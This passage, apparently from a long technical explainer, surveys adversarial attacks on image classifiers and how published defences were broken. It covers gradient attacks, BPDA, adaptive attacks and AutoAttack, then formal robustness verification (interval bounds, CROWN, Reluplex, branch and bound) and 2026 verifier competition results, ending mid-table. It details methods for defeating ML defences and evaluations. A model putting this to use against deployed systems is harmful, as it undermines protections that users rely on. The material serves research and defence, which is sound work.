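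Ten random starts would therefore all fail only about once in a million attempts. This calculation requires knowing that three quarters of the square leads to an adversarial example, and nobody knows this share for a real network. If n independent random starts all fail, a standard statistical argument gives 95% confidence that the attack would succeed from less than about 3/n of the starting points in the ball. With 100,000 failures, that is 0.003%. This bound applies only to this particular attack, and another method might find an adversarial example immediately.

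A gradient can also vanish because of rounding. Suppose both class scores in the example are multiplied by 1,000. The network's predicted classes stay the same, but the margin at (0.2, 0.6) is now 700, so the wrong class has a probability of about e^(−700). Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, and the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes zero too. The margin still has a nonzero gradient, so an attack that uses the Carlini–Wagner loss succeeds.

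Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found the same problem in a published defence for CIFAR-10. Nearly every coordinate of the gradient was zero, which made PGD on the cross-entropy ineffective. Dividing the scores by a constant was enough to give a much more accurate estimate of robustness. In their main evaluation, a cross-entropy attack left the network's accuracy at 79.67%, while a combination of four attacks reduced it to 40.22%.

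### Training on the attacks

Adversarial training puts an attack inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the goal as a problem in robust optimisation:

minimise over the weights θ: the average over examples (x, y) of [maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

where δ ranges over all the changes that the ball allows. The inner maximum is the worst-case loss, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. In practice, the developer runs PGD on each training example and then updates the weights as if the altered example were the real one.

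If the true inner maximum is small enough at an input, no attack within the ball can succeed there. PGD gives only a lower bound on that maximum, so Mądry and colleagues needed evidence that it comes close. (Certified training uses a proved upper bound instead, and some methods mix the two.)

They ran PGD from many random points and found that the loss rose steadily and soon levelled off. For each of five test images, they compared the final losses from 100,000 starts. The values were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers, even though the end points were about as far apart as random points in the ball. The ball seemed to contain many separate peaks of similar height. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find a much better maximum than PGD. They acknowledged that isolated higher peaks could exist but argued that these would be hard to find,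 and drew a comparison with cryptography, where systems are designed to resist only adversaries with limited computing power.

All 100,000 runs used the same method, so the experiment supports a narrower conclusion than its size suggests. If a network's design makes its gradients useless, repeated runs can give similar results that are all wrong.

Later tests are better evidence, and they mostly support the conjecture for the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained. Croce and Hein's four attacks lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, and the MNIST network's from 89.62% to 88.50%. On MNIST, nearly all of the reduction came from Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients and lowered accuracy to 88.56% by itself. Gradient-based attacks can therefore miss adversarial examples that a cruder search finds. This is consistent with the conjecture, which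 concerns only gradient-based attacks.

### Defences that passed their tests and failed later

Many other defences looked at least as good as adversarial training when their designers tested them. An early example was defensive distillation, which trains a second network to reproduce the softened output probabilities of the first. It cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's new attacks succeeded against it on 100% of images. The older attacks had failed because the final probabilities were so close to 0 and 1 that the gradients vanished, much as in the example with scores multiplied by 1,000.

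Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, looked for this kind of failure in nine defences from ICLR 2018. All nine claimed to resist an attacker with full knowledge of the network but offered no proof. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design leaves an attacker without a useful gradient to follow. The researchers defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. The two defences that held up both used adversarial training, though one had claimed only modest robustness.

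A defence can make gradients useless to an attacker in several ways. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding jumps from one row to the next, so it has no useful slope. Athalye and colleagues got around this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which runs the real network forwards but substitutes a smooth approximation of the encoding when calculating gradients backwards. Other defences apply a random transformation to each input, so the gradient from a single run may point the wrong way. Attackers can average the gradient over many runs to correct for this. A defence that repeatedly processes its input acts like an extremely deep network, in which gradients can shrink to nothing or grow without limit.

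Researchers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues report that almost no defence papers did this in 2017 and nearly all did by 2020. They examined thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and circumvented every one. This table gives selected results from both papers.

| Defence | Re-evaluated by | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
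|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | Athalye and colleagues | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | Athalye and colleagues | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | Athalye and colleagues | 32.8% | 0% |
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | Tramèr and colleagues | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Tramèr and colleagues | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | Tramèr and colleagues | 48.4% | 0% |
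| Mixup inference | Tramèr and colleagues | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | Tramèr and colleagues | 50% | 32% |

Random resizing and padding was a defence for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and the other defences were for CIFAR-10. The radius is about 0.031 in every row except ensemble diversity, where it is 0.01.

Some defences kept some accuracy under attack, but generally not because of the defence itself. Mixup inference was applied to a network that already scored 42.5% without it. In Athalye and colleagues' tests, adversarial training alone gives 47%, so adding thermometer encoding made the network less robust. ME-Net and k-winners-take-all, when combined with adversarial training, also did worse than adversarial training alone. The attack used in training was probably too weak to find the adversarial examples that mattered, so the networks never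 learned to resist them.

Some of the original evaluations had stopped too early. The ensemble diversity defence trains several networks to disagree about which wrong answers are likely, and its designers had tested it with ten steps of PGD. When Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps, and 7% when they ran the attack three times on each image. They then switched to an attack that starts from a misclassified image far from the original and moves closer. This reduced accuracy to 5%, and repeating it a few times reduced accuracy to zero. The designers had also run several other attacks, but some were so similar to PGD that they were likely to fail whenever it did.

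A more careful evaluation failed because of its loss function. One defence used a separate detector for each class to reject suspicious inputs. Its designers tested it with an attack tailored to the whole system, and Tramèr and colleagues initially expected the defence to hold up. But the designers' attack tried to raise the detector scores for all the wrong classes at once, when an attacker only has to fool the detector for the class that the network predicts. When Tramèr and colleagues targeted one class at a time, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11% for one version of the defence and from 55% to 37% for another.

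These papers do not show how often defences fail in general. Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas and skipped any they expected to fail in the same way as one already chosen. They did not drop any after seeing the results, though, and all thirteen had passed peer review. The designers of twelve confirmed that the new evaluations were accurate.

### Warning signs

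Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that an attack is failing because of bad gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than a many-step attack.
- An attack without access to the network's gradients does better than one with access.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger radius does not make the attack more successful.

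The designers of the error-correcting code defence overlooked one of these signs. They reported nearly 40% accuracy at a radius of 0.5. At that radius, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, which a network can give only one label, so with ten equally common classes, true robust accuracy can't exceed 10%. The designers took the fall in accuracy at larger radii as evidence that their gradients were sound. Tramèr and colleagues traced the problem to numerically unstable operations in the code that combined the networks' outputs.

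The absence of warning signs is much weaker evidence than their presence. Athalye and colleagues had cautioned that their list might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat it as a test that a defence could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that passing it doesn't show that a defence is free of gradient obfuscation, especially if the defence adds random noise inside the network.

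### The dispute over CLEVER

If robustness scores depend so heavily on the attack, one solution might be to measure robustness without one. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a score called CLEVER, which estimates a radius within which no adversarial example exists. Like Zakrzewski's grid method, it relies on a limit to how steeply the function can change:

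safe radius ≥ margin at x / steepest slope of the margin near x

For the ℓ∞ norm, the slope at a point is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's coordinates. If there are several wrong classes, one repeats the calculation for each and takes the smallest radius. The inequality is a theorem as long as that radius stays within the region where the slope was measured.

The steepest slope is hard to find, so CLEVER estimates it by calculating the gradient at many random points and applying extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. This was fast enough for large ImageNet networks, which the exact methods of the time could not handle.

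CLEVER does well on the two-neuron network with c = 1.5. The slope is 0 in the triangle where both ReLUs are off and 2 everywhere else, so a modest sample will almost certainly include a point with slope 2. The estimate is then 1.5/2 = 0.75, which is the exact critical radius, even though an attack from the centre finds nothing.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." His counterexample adds a step to the network that rounds each input up to the nearest multiple of 1/255. The rounding barely changes what the network computes, and (1, 0) remains an adversarial example for the two-neuron network. But the rounded function is flat almost everywhere, so every sampled gradient is zero, and CLEVER rates the network as perfectly robust.

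The theorem behind CLEVER does not cover functions that jump, so Goodfellow also replaced each jump with a very steep ramp. The theorem applies to the new function, but if the ramps are narrow enough, random samples will almost never land on one. Goodfellow also objected that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a user who gets a good score can't tell whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed.

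Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that they had designed the score for developers who know how their own network works and could therefore handle the rounding step with BPDA. They tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network, with and without two kinds of input processing that hide gradients. For the most likely wrong class, the average score was 0.142 without processing, 0.102 with reduced colour depth and 0.115 with JPEG compression. The score did not rise when gradients were hidden, and it stayed below 0.206, the average size of the change a Carlini–Wagner attack needed.

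This answers the staircase example but not the broader objection. Goodfellow had already accepted that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates for a user who knows what is hiding the gradient and can remove it. Judging by the record of broken defences, designers often don't seem to know. Weng and colleagues' first paper also cited improved scores after defensive distillation as evidence for CLEVER, although Carlini and Wagner had already found that distillation adds little security. CLEVER remains useful as an estimate, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a 2026 review, still describes it as one. But a sample can miss a small steep region, just as random starts can miss an adversarial example, so a CLEVER score is closer to a test result than to a proof.

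### Standard attacks and leaderboards

Guidelines were another response. Carlini and colleagues, including Mądry and Goodfellow, published advice on evaluating defences in 2019. Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow it could get the evaluation wrong, and concluded that researchers needed a test that required no tuning. They called theirs AutoAttack. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

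- a version of PGD that uses cross-entropy and adjusts its own step size
- the same method with a loss that divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so that multiplying all the scores by a constant makes no difference
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification
- Square Attack

The self-adjusting version of PGD starts with steps of 2ε, so it can cross the whole ball. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if too few recent steps have raised the loss or if the best result has stopped improving. After halving, it continues from the best point so far.

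An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The variety matters because each attack sometimes fails badly. On one CIFAR-10 network, the cross-entropy attack left accuracy at 89.48%, while the attack with the rescaled loss reduced it to zero.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recent papers, excluding defences that use randomness. Accuracy was lower than the original paper reported for all but one network, where the difference was 0.03 percentage points. The reduction was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight, but about three quarters of the published figures were within 10 points of AutoAttack's. Most of the more robust networks used some form of adversarial training. The most robust CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 8/255 had an accuracy of 59.53% under AutoAttack and 89.69% on unmodified images.

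RobustBench turned this kind of test into a public leaderboard. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes it as covering more than 120 defences and listing two figures for each: its accuracy under AutoAttack and its best known robust accuracy. The second figure is needed because a stronger attack may appear after a defence is listed. The paper also replaces AutoAttack's hand-picked combination of attacks with one assembled by an algorithm.

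Tramèr and colleagues doubt that any automatic tool can be enough. AutoAttack left a k-winners-take-all network with 18.50% accuracy, while their own attack, which averages gradients over thousands of nearby points, reduced its accuracy to 0.16%. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to defences that reject suspicious inputs. They add that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. A fixed test is especially vulnerable because designers can keep adjusting a defence until it passes, even if they don't intend to game the test. Croce and Hein themselves describe AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not a definitive one.

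### How much weight should a failed attack carry?

The reasons for relying on attacks are mainly practical. Attacks work on networks far larger than most proof methods can handle, and on complete systems that include image compression, random noise or detectors. In 2020, Croce and Hein judged that defences with proofs could not yet match adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large radii. A developer who accepted only proofs would probably have had to choose a less robust network.

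Attacks also make false claims easy to refute. Mądry and colleagues released their networks and invited others to break them. If a network loses only three points of accuracy after years of such attempts, there is some reason to trust it. Goodfellow and Papernot point to a precedent in software security. Fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs, proves nothing about the inputs it doesn't try, but it has done a lot to improve security.

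The argument against relying on failed attacks is that they are not independent evidence of robustness. Twenty attacks that all follow the same misleading gradient provide little more evidence than one. It is also difficult to judge how hard the evaluators tried, and designers who test their own defence have little incentive to break it. Most importantly, a real attacker sees the finished defence and can design an attack for it, so a defence that withstood older attacks may still fail against a new one.

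Failed attacks are therefore most informative when they differ in kind, when independent researchers who know the defence designed some of them, and when the same attacks succeed at larger radii. A simple defence also helps, because it gives an attack fewer ways to fail by accident. Tramèr and colleagues used similar reasoning to decide when to stop attacking the defence with a detector for each class. That defence showed no sign of hiding gradients, and doubling the number of steps and adding restarts lowered its accuracy by only one more point, though they still called their conclusion empirical.

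A proof can replace this kind of judgement when one is available. The MNIST network that did best under AutoAttack came from certified training. Attacks in the original paper had left its accuracy at 96.38%, and AutoAttack reduced this to 93.96%. A verifier had proved that at least 93.32% of the test images were robust, so no future attack within the same ball can lower the accuracy by more than a further 0.64 points.

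### Language models

Defences for systems that take both images and text had not improved much by 2026. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a continuing cycle in which researchers propose defences and others break them with adaptive attacks. Adversarial training still holds up in tests, but the paper says it scales poorly to larger models, does not carry over from one kind of attack to another, and lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. The paper concludes that no defence combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness well enough for multimodal systems in use.

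Images given to such a system are still lists of numbers, so gradient attacks apply to them much as before. Text is harder to test because a small step along a gradient does not usually turn one word into another. Text also has no obvious equivalent of the perturbation ball, since changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning or leave it intact. An attack on text can therefore fail for reasons unrelated to the model's robustness.

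What counts as a failure is also less clear when the output is text. Tramèr and colleagues faced this problem with the one defence in their study that wasn't for images, a detector of adversarial examples for speech recognition. Merely changing the transcript typically just produces misspellings, so they made the system output phrases they had chosen. They also dropped the fixed radius and measured how large a change to the audio the attack needed. The median was 41 without the defence and 46 with it, on a scale of 65,536.

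## How can a computer prove that no adversarial example exists?

A proof of robustness has to cover every input in the perturbation ball, which contains far too many to test individually. Verifiers instead calculate with sets of inputs. A verifier works out bounds on what each neuron could output for any input in the ball, then uses them to find a lower bound on the margin.

Exact limits take a lot of computation to find, so most verifiers start with a relaxation, an easier problem that allows everything the real network can do and some things it can't. These extra possibilities can lower the calculated minimum but never raise it, so the result is a valid lower bound, though it may be loose.

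### Intervals

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. In the two-neuron network, x1 and x2 each lie between −1 and 1. The inputs to the ReLUs are z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2, so both lie between −2 and 2, and the outputs y1 and y2 lie between 0 and 2. The margin is c − y1 − y2, so it is at least c − 4.

The exact worst case is c − 2. IBP misses it because intervals don't record how the neurons depend on each other. Here z1 reaches 2 only at the corner (1, 1), and z2 reaches 2 only at (1, −1), but IBP subtracts both maximums as if they could occur together. For c = 2.5, IBP's bound is −1.5, so it can't prove that no adversarial example exists, even though the exact worst case is 0.5.

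### The triangle relaxation

Suppose a verifier has bounded a ReLU's input z between l and u. If l is at least 0, the ReLU is always on and y = z. If u is at most 0, it is always off and y = 0. Neither case needs a relaxation. If l is negative and u is positive, the ReLU is unstable, and its graph bends at zero, between l and u.

A linear programming solver, which finds the exact minimum of a linear formula under linear constraints, can't handle the bend directly. It can handle the smallest triangle that contains the graph:

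y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Here l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper side of the triangle is y ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding this limit for both neurons gives

y1 + y2 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2

This is at most 3, so the margin is at least c − 3. The improvement over IBP comes from x2 cancelling out, which can happen only because the formulas still refer to the inputs. The remaining error comes from the triangles, which allow each ReLU to output up to 1.5 at (1, 0), where both output 1. For c = 2.5 the bound is −0.5, so the proof fails even though the true worst-case margin is 0.5.

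### Passing lines backwards through the network

Linear programs are slow for large networks. A faster approach keeps just one line above and one line below each unstable ReLU. The upper line is the top side of the triangle, and the lower line is y ≥ αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. CROWN and DeepPoly, two widely used methods, both work this way. As Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, describe it, CROWN proceeds backwards from the output:

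1. Write the margin as a linear formula in the outputs of the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each unstable ReLU's output with one of its two lines: the lower line if its coefficient is positive, the upper line if it is negative.
3. Substitute the formulas for the ReLUs' inputs, which gives a linear formula in the outputs of the layer before.
4. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain, then minimise the formula over the ball.

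The last step is easy because it is the same calculation as for a linear classifier. In the two-neuron network, both outputs have negative coefficients, so the calculation uses only the upper lines and the answer is again c − 3.

When the bound uses a neuron's lower line, it depends on the choice of α. Every α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so a verifier can use gradient ascent to search for values that give a tighter one. Getting stuck does less harm than in a gradient attack, because the bound is still true, only looser than necessary. The calculation also runs efficiently on GPUs, which makes it up to a few orders of magnitude faster than linear programming.

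The verifier needs a neuron's l and u before it can draw the lines. It usually finds them by applying the same procedure to each neuron in turn, treating that neuron's input as the margin. Loose limits in early layers therefore loosen the limits in later ones.

### Two vocabularies for the same bounds

Formal-methods researchers reached many of these bounds through abstract interpretation, a framework they had developed to prove properties of ordinary software. It replaces the set of values a program could produce with a simpler set that contains them all. The simpler sets it can use make up an abstract domain, and a rule called an abstract transformer computes a new set after each operation. The rule is sound if the new set contains every value the operation could produce from values in the old one. Optimisation researchers would call the same construction a relaxation. IBP, for example,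 is abstract interpretation in which the sets are boxes.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, worked out how the methods correspond:

| Lines around an unstable ReLU | Abstract interpretation | Machine learning and optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Upper and lower lines are parallel | DeepZ | Fast-Lin |
| Lower line has its own slope | DeepPoly | CROWN |

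DeepZ describes its shapes as zonotopes, which are boxes that a linear map has stretched, slanted or flattened. To keep the shape a zonotope after a ReLU, DeepZ bounds the ReLU between two parallel lines. In the example, the lower line would be y ≥ z/2, which allows an output of −1 when z = −2, even though a ReLU never outputs a negative number. CROWN and DeepPoly don't need the lines to be parallel, and they usually prove more.

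Eric Wong and Zico Kolter derived the same bounds in a third way, using linear programming duality. A dual solution gives each inequality a weight, and the weighted inequalities add up to a bound. In the example, the inequalities y1 ≤ z1/2 + 1, y2 ≤ z2/2 + 1 and x1 ≤ 1 each get a weight of 1. Their sum simplifies to y1 + y2 ≤ 3, which again makes the margin at least c − 3. Any valid set of weights proves some bound, so a verifier can choose them with a quick rule instead of solving for the best ones. Salman and colleagues showed that Wong and Kolter's method becomes Fast-Lin with one choice of slopes and CROWN with another.

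Semidefinite relaxations describe a ReLU with input z and output y by three conditions: y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0. They replace the products with new variables and require the table of products to be positive semidefinite, a condition that every genuine table of products meets. This can capture relationships between neurons that separate triangles miss. The bounds are usually the tightest of those described so far, but the calculation is very slow. Wang and colleagues' method certified more images than a leading semidefinite method and took about a thousandth of the time.

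### Finishing the proof by splitting

When a bound is inconclusive, a verifier can divide the problem into cases and bound each one separately. This is branch and bound. For the two-neuron network with c = 2.5, the triangle relaxation gives:

| Case | Lower bound on the margin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole square | −0.5 | undecided |
| First ReLU off | 0.5 | proved |
| First ReLU on | −0.5 | undecided |
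| First on, second off | 0.5 | proved |
| Both on | 0.5 | proved |

If the first ReLU is off, y1 is 0 and y2 is at most 2, so the margin is at least 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. If the first ReLU is on, y1 is exactly x1 + x2, but the triangle relaxation still allows the second ReLU to output 1 at the corner (1, 1), where its true output is 0. Splitting on the second ReLU removes that error.

Three proved cases now cover the whole square, one fewer than the four on/off combinations. In a large network the reduction can be enormous, because proving a case also proves every smaller case within it. Once every unstable ReLU is fixed on or off, no relaxation is left and the bound is exact. The method is therefore complete, though it may need exponentially many cases.

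### Reluplex

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) is an exact method built on the simplex algorithm, the classic way to solve linear programs. Simplex starts with values that may violate the limits on some variables, then fixes these violations one at a time while keeping all the linear equations true. Reluplex uses separate variables for each ReLU's input and output, and also allows their values to temporarily violate the ReLU function.

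Take the fragile version of the example, with c = 1.5. An adversarial example is a point in the square where y1 + y2 is at least 1.5. One possible run of Reluplex finds it like this:

| Repair | x1 | x2 | z1 | y1 | z2 | y2 | Next problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y1 + y2 is below 1.5 |
| Raise y1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | y1 doesn't match z1 |
| Raise z1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | x1 is above 1 |
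| Lower x1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | y2 doesn't match z2 |
| Raise y2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |

The result is the point (1, 0.5), where the margin is −0.5. Reluplex never had to decide in advance whether either ReLU was on.

Repairs can also repeat without making progress, so in their experiments Katz and colleagues split on a ReLU once the program had repaired it five times. They also tightened the limits on variables during the search, which often showed that other ReLUs could be in only one state. Splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle all the rest. When the program found a contradiction, it identified the split that had caused it and could undo several splits at once, a technique borrowed from SAT solvers.

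Reluplex did much better than general-purpose tools. Given eight simple problems about two of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, it solved all eight, while the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three and none of four logic-based tools solved more than two within four hours. Reluplex was still slow by later standards. It proved one property, about a distant, much slower aircraft, for 41 of the 45 networks, in an average of about two hours and 40 minutes each, and timed out on the other four. It also found an input on which one network's output differed from that of the look-up table it was meant to replace.

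### One binary variable per ReLU

A mixed-integer program can describe a ReLU exactly. Tjeng and colleagues used four inequalities and a variable a that must be 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

If a is 1, the second and fourth inequalities force y to equal z. If a is 0, the first and third force y to be 0. An off-the-shelf solver can then search for the point with the lowest margin.

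These solvers use branch and bound themselves. They begin by letting a take any value between 0 and 1. In the example, where l = −2 and u = 2, the upper limits become y ≤ 2a and y ≤ z + 2 − 2a. The value of a that allows the largest y is (z + 2)/4, which makes both limits equal to z/2 + 1. This is the upper side of the triangle, so the exact encoding becomes the triangle relaxation when a solver drops the whole-number requirement.

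The limits l and u strongly affect the speed of the check. Tjeng and colleagues first calculated them with intervals, then used slower linear programs only for neurons whose state was still uncertain. On one MNIST network, the complete check took an average of 3.5 seconds per image, compared with 7.8 seconds without the interval step. It took 58 seconds when they calculated the limits for all possible images instead of just the perturbation ball, because the solver had to examine about 650 cases per image instead of two.

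Their program was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest adversarial change, and it could check networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. Most of those ReLUs were stable within the small balls tested, so they needed no binary variable.

### Branch and bound on GPUs

Linear programming solvers are hard to run efficiently on GPUs, but GPUs can compute fast linear bounds for many cases at once. Until 2021, methods using these bounds could set a ReLU's output to zero or to its input after a split, but they could not use the condition that defined the case. They therefore still minimised over the whole ball, including points that belonged to other cases. Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with the same pair of neurons, x + y and x − y.

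The missing condition does no harm in the two-neuron network, but it can matter for other formulas. Suppose the first ReLU is off, so x1 + x2 ≤ 0, and the verifier wants an upper limit on x1 + 2·x2. Over the whole square the maximum is 3, at (1, 1), a point that breaks the condition. For any β ≥ 0, every point in the case satisfies

x1 + 2·x2 ≤ x1 + 2·x2 − β(x1 + x2)

because x1 + x2 is never positive there. The right-hand side is easy to maximise over the whole square. With β = 0 the limit is 3, with β = 0.5 it is 2, and with β = 1 it is 1, which is the exact maximum for this case.

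β-CROWN attaches a number like this to every split and improves all of them by gradient ascent, together with the slopes α. It can also discard many combinations of on and off that no input produces. On a standard set of CIFAR-10 problems, this made branch and bound up to 1,000 times faster than it had been with linear programs.

The order of the splits matters too. A common rule estimates how much each possible split would improve the bound, and a refinement briefly tries the most promising candidates. If time runs out, the lowest bound among the remaining cases is still a valid lower bound on the margin.

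### What the hardness result means in practice

Katz and colleagues showed that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear conditions is NP-complete. One part of the proof is that a proposed input is easy to check by running the network on it. The harder part is that a method that solved every such problem quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly. 3-SAT asks whether variables can be set to true or false so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition requires at least one of three variables to have a specified value.

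The proof builds a network out of the conditions. If q1, q2 and q3 are 1 for true and 0 for false, then

1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3)

is 1 when at least one statement is true and 0 when none is. The network adds these results, and the verification question is whether the total can equal the number of conditions.

To stop the inputs from taking values such as 0.5, Katz and colleagues require ReLU(δ − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + δ) to be at most δ, where δ is tiny. As printed, this condition still allows x = 0.5, where the sum is 0. The theorem is still correct, because the proof can instead require x − ReLU(2x − 1) to be 0. This expression is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1, so only those two values satisfy the requirement.

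No exact verifier can be fast on every ReLU network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Some proofs of robustness probably also have to be extremely long, no matter how good the verifier is.

The result is a weak guide to how hard any particular network is to analyse. The networks in the proof encode logic puzzles, and a trained image classifier may be far easier. Size is also a poor guide to difficulty, because only unstable ReLUs need splitting. Tjeng and colleagues handled 100,000 ReLUs over small balls, while Reluplex sometimes timed out on 300 over the wide input ranges of the aircraft properties. The theorem doesn't apply to relaxations, because they are allowed to return "unknown".

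One benchmark in the 2026 verification competition turns random 3-SAT problems into networks, much as the proof does. Ladner and colleagues report that four programs solved all 100 of them, so some networks built to be hard in principle can still be verified in practice. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the problems had at most 100 variables, which is small for a modern SAT solver.

### The single-neuron barrier

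By 2019 researchers had proposed many ways to choose the lines around a ReLU. Salman and colleagues showed that even the best choice has a limit. The triangle is the smallest convex region that contains a ReLU's graph, so no method that relaxes each ReLU separately, as a function of its input z alone, can beat a linear program that uses the full triangle for every ReLU. Salman and colleagues also proved that taking the dual of the original, unrelaxed problem leads to the same limit.

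To measure the limit, they solved these linear programs exactly, including one for each neuron's upper bound and one for its lower bound. This took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table shows results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, converting the paper's error rates to accuracies. The exact solver could run for up to an hour on each problem.

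| Training | ε | Certified by a fast dual method | Certified by the best triangle bounds | Certified by the exact solver | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 64.89% | 73.59% | 86.52% | 89.84% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 28.66% | 38.41% | 65.63% | 83.75% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 81.68% | 82.76% | 85.55% | 85.55% |

For the adversarially trained network, the exact solver proved robustness for 27 percentage points more of the test set than the best triangle bounds could. No other choice of lines would have closed that gap. The gap is small in the last row because certified training had made that network easier to verify with this kind of bound.

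In the two-neuron network, the barrier is c − 3. Relaxing several neurons together is one way to get past it. The multi-neuron constraint of Singh and colleagues, y1 + y2 ≤ 1 + x1, raises the bound to the exact answer, c − 2.

Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, found that a verifier can get past the barrier while still treating neurons separately. The triangle describes a ReLU in terms of the single number z = x1 + x2 and so ignores the separate limits on x1 and x2. Their relaxation keeps them. For the two neurons it gives

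y1 ≤ 1 + x1,  y1 ≤ 1 + x2,  y2 ≤ 1 + x1,  y2 ≤ 1 − x2

The triangle's upper bound on y1 is the average of the first two inequalities. Adding y1 ≤ 1 + x2 and y2 ≤ 1 − x2, each of which involves only one neuron, gives y1 + y2 ≤ 2, so the margin is at least c − 2, which is again the exact answer.

A neuron with 100 inputs can need about 5 × 10³⁰ inequalities of this kind, but a verifier doesn't have to list them all. It can solve the triangle version first, find an inequality that the solution violates, add it and solve again. In the example, the triangle solution at (1, 0) has y1 = 1.5, which violates y1 ≤ 1 + x2. Finding the most violated inequality takes time proportional to the number of inputs. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues also built a fast version that doesn't use a linear programming solver, and it certified more images than the best possible triangle bounds did.

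Branch and bound also gets past the barrier, because each split replaces a triangle with an exact line. Later versions of α,β-CROWN, the verifier built around β-CROWN, combine splitting with cutting planes. These are extra inequalities, like those of Singh and Tjandraatmadja, that the real network always satisfies but the relaxed one may violate.

### What verifiers could do in 2026

The 2026 competition tested 13 programs. Its main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems in total. Most programs ran on a cloud machine with a single GPU. The best program on each benchmark earned 100 points and the others a proportional share, so the highest possible score was 2,400.

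| Rank | Program | Score | Instances solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 |

The leading programs draw on all the approaches described above. PyRAT uses abstract interpretation with zonotopes. NeuralSAT adds the conflict analysis of SAT solvers to bound propagation. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent, and it solved only 56 fewer instances than the winner. They also work on an older verifier, nnenum, which came eleventh.

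SuperSimple is a deliberately basic program that runs a PGD attack, tries CROWN with and without optimised slopes, and then stops. It solved 46% of the instances without splitting, although more than half of those came from one benchmark of very small text classifiers. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark it proved nothing, because the designers had removed every image that plain CROWN could certify. α,β-CROWN proved 127 of the remaining cases, which gives an idea of how much splitting and tighter bounds add.

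The winner's results varied widely between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Time limit per instance | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu aircraft networks | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
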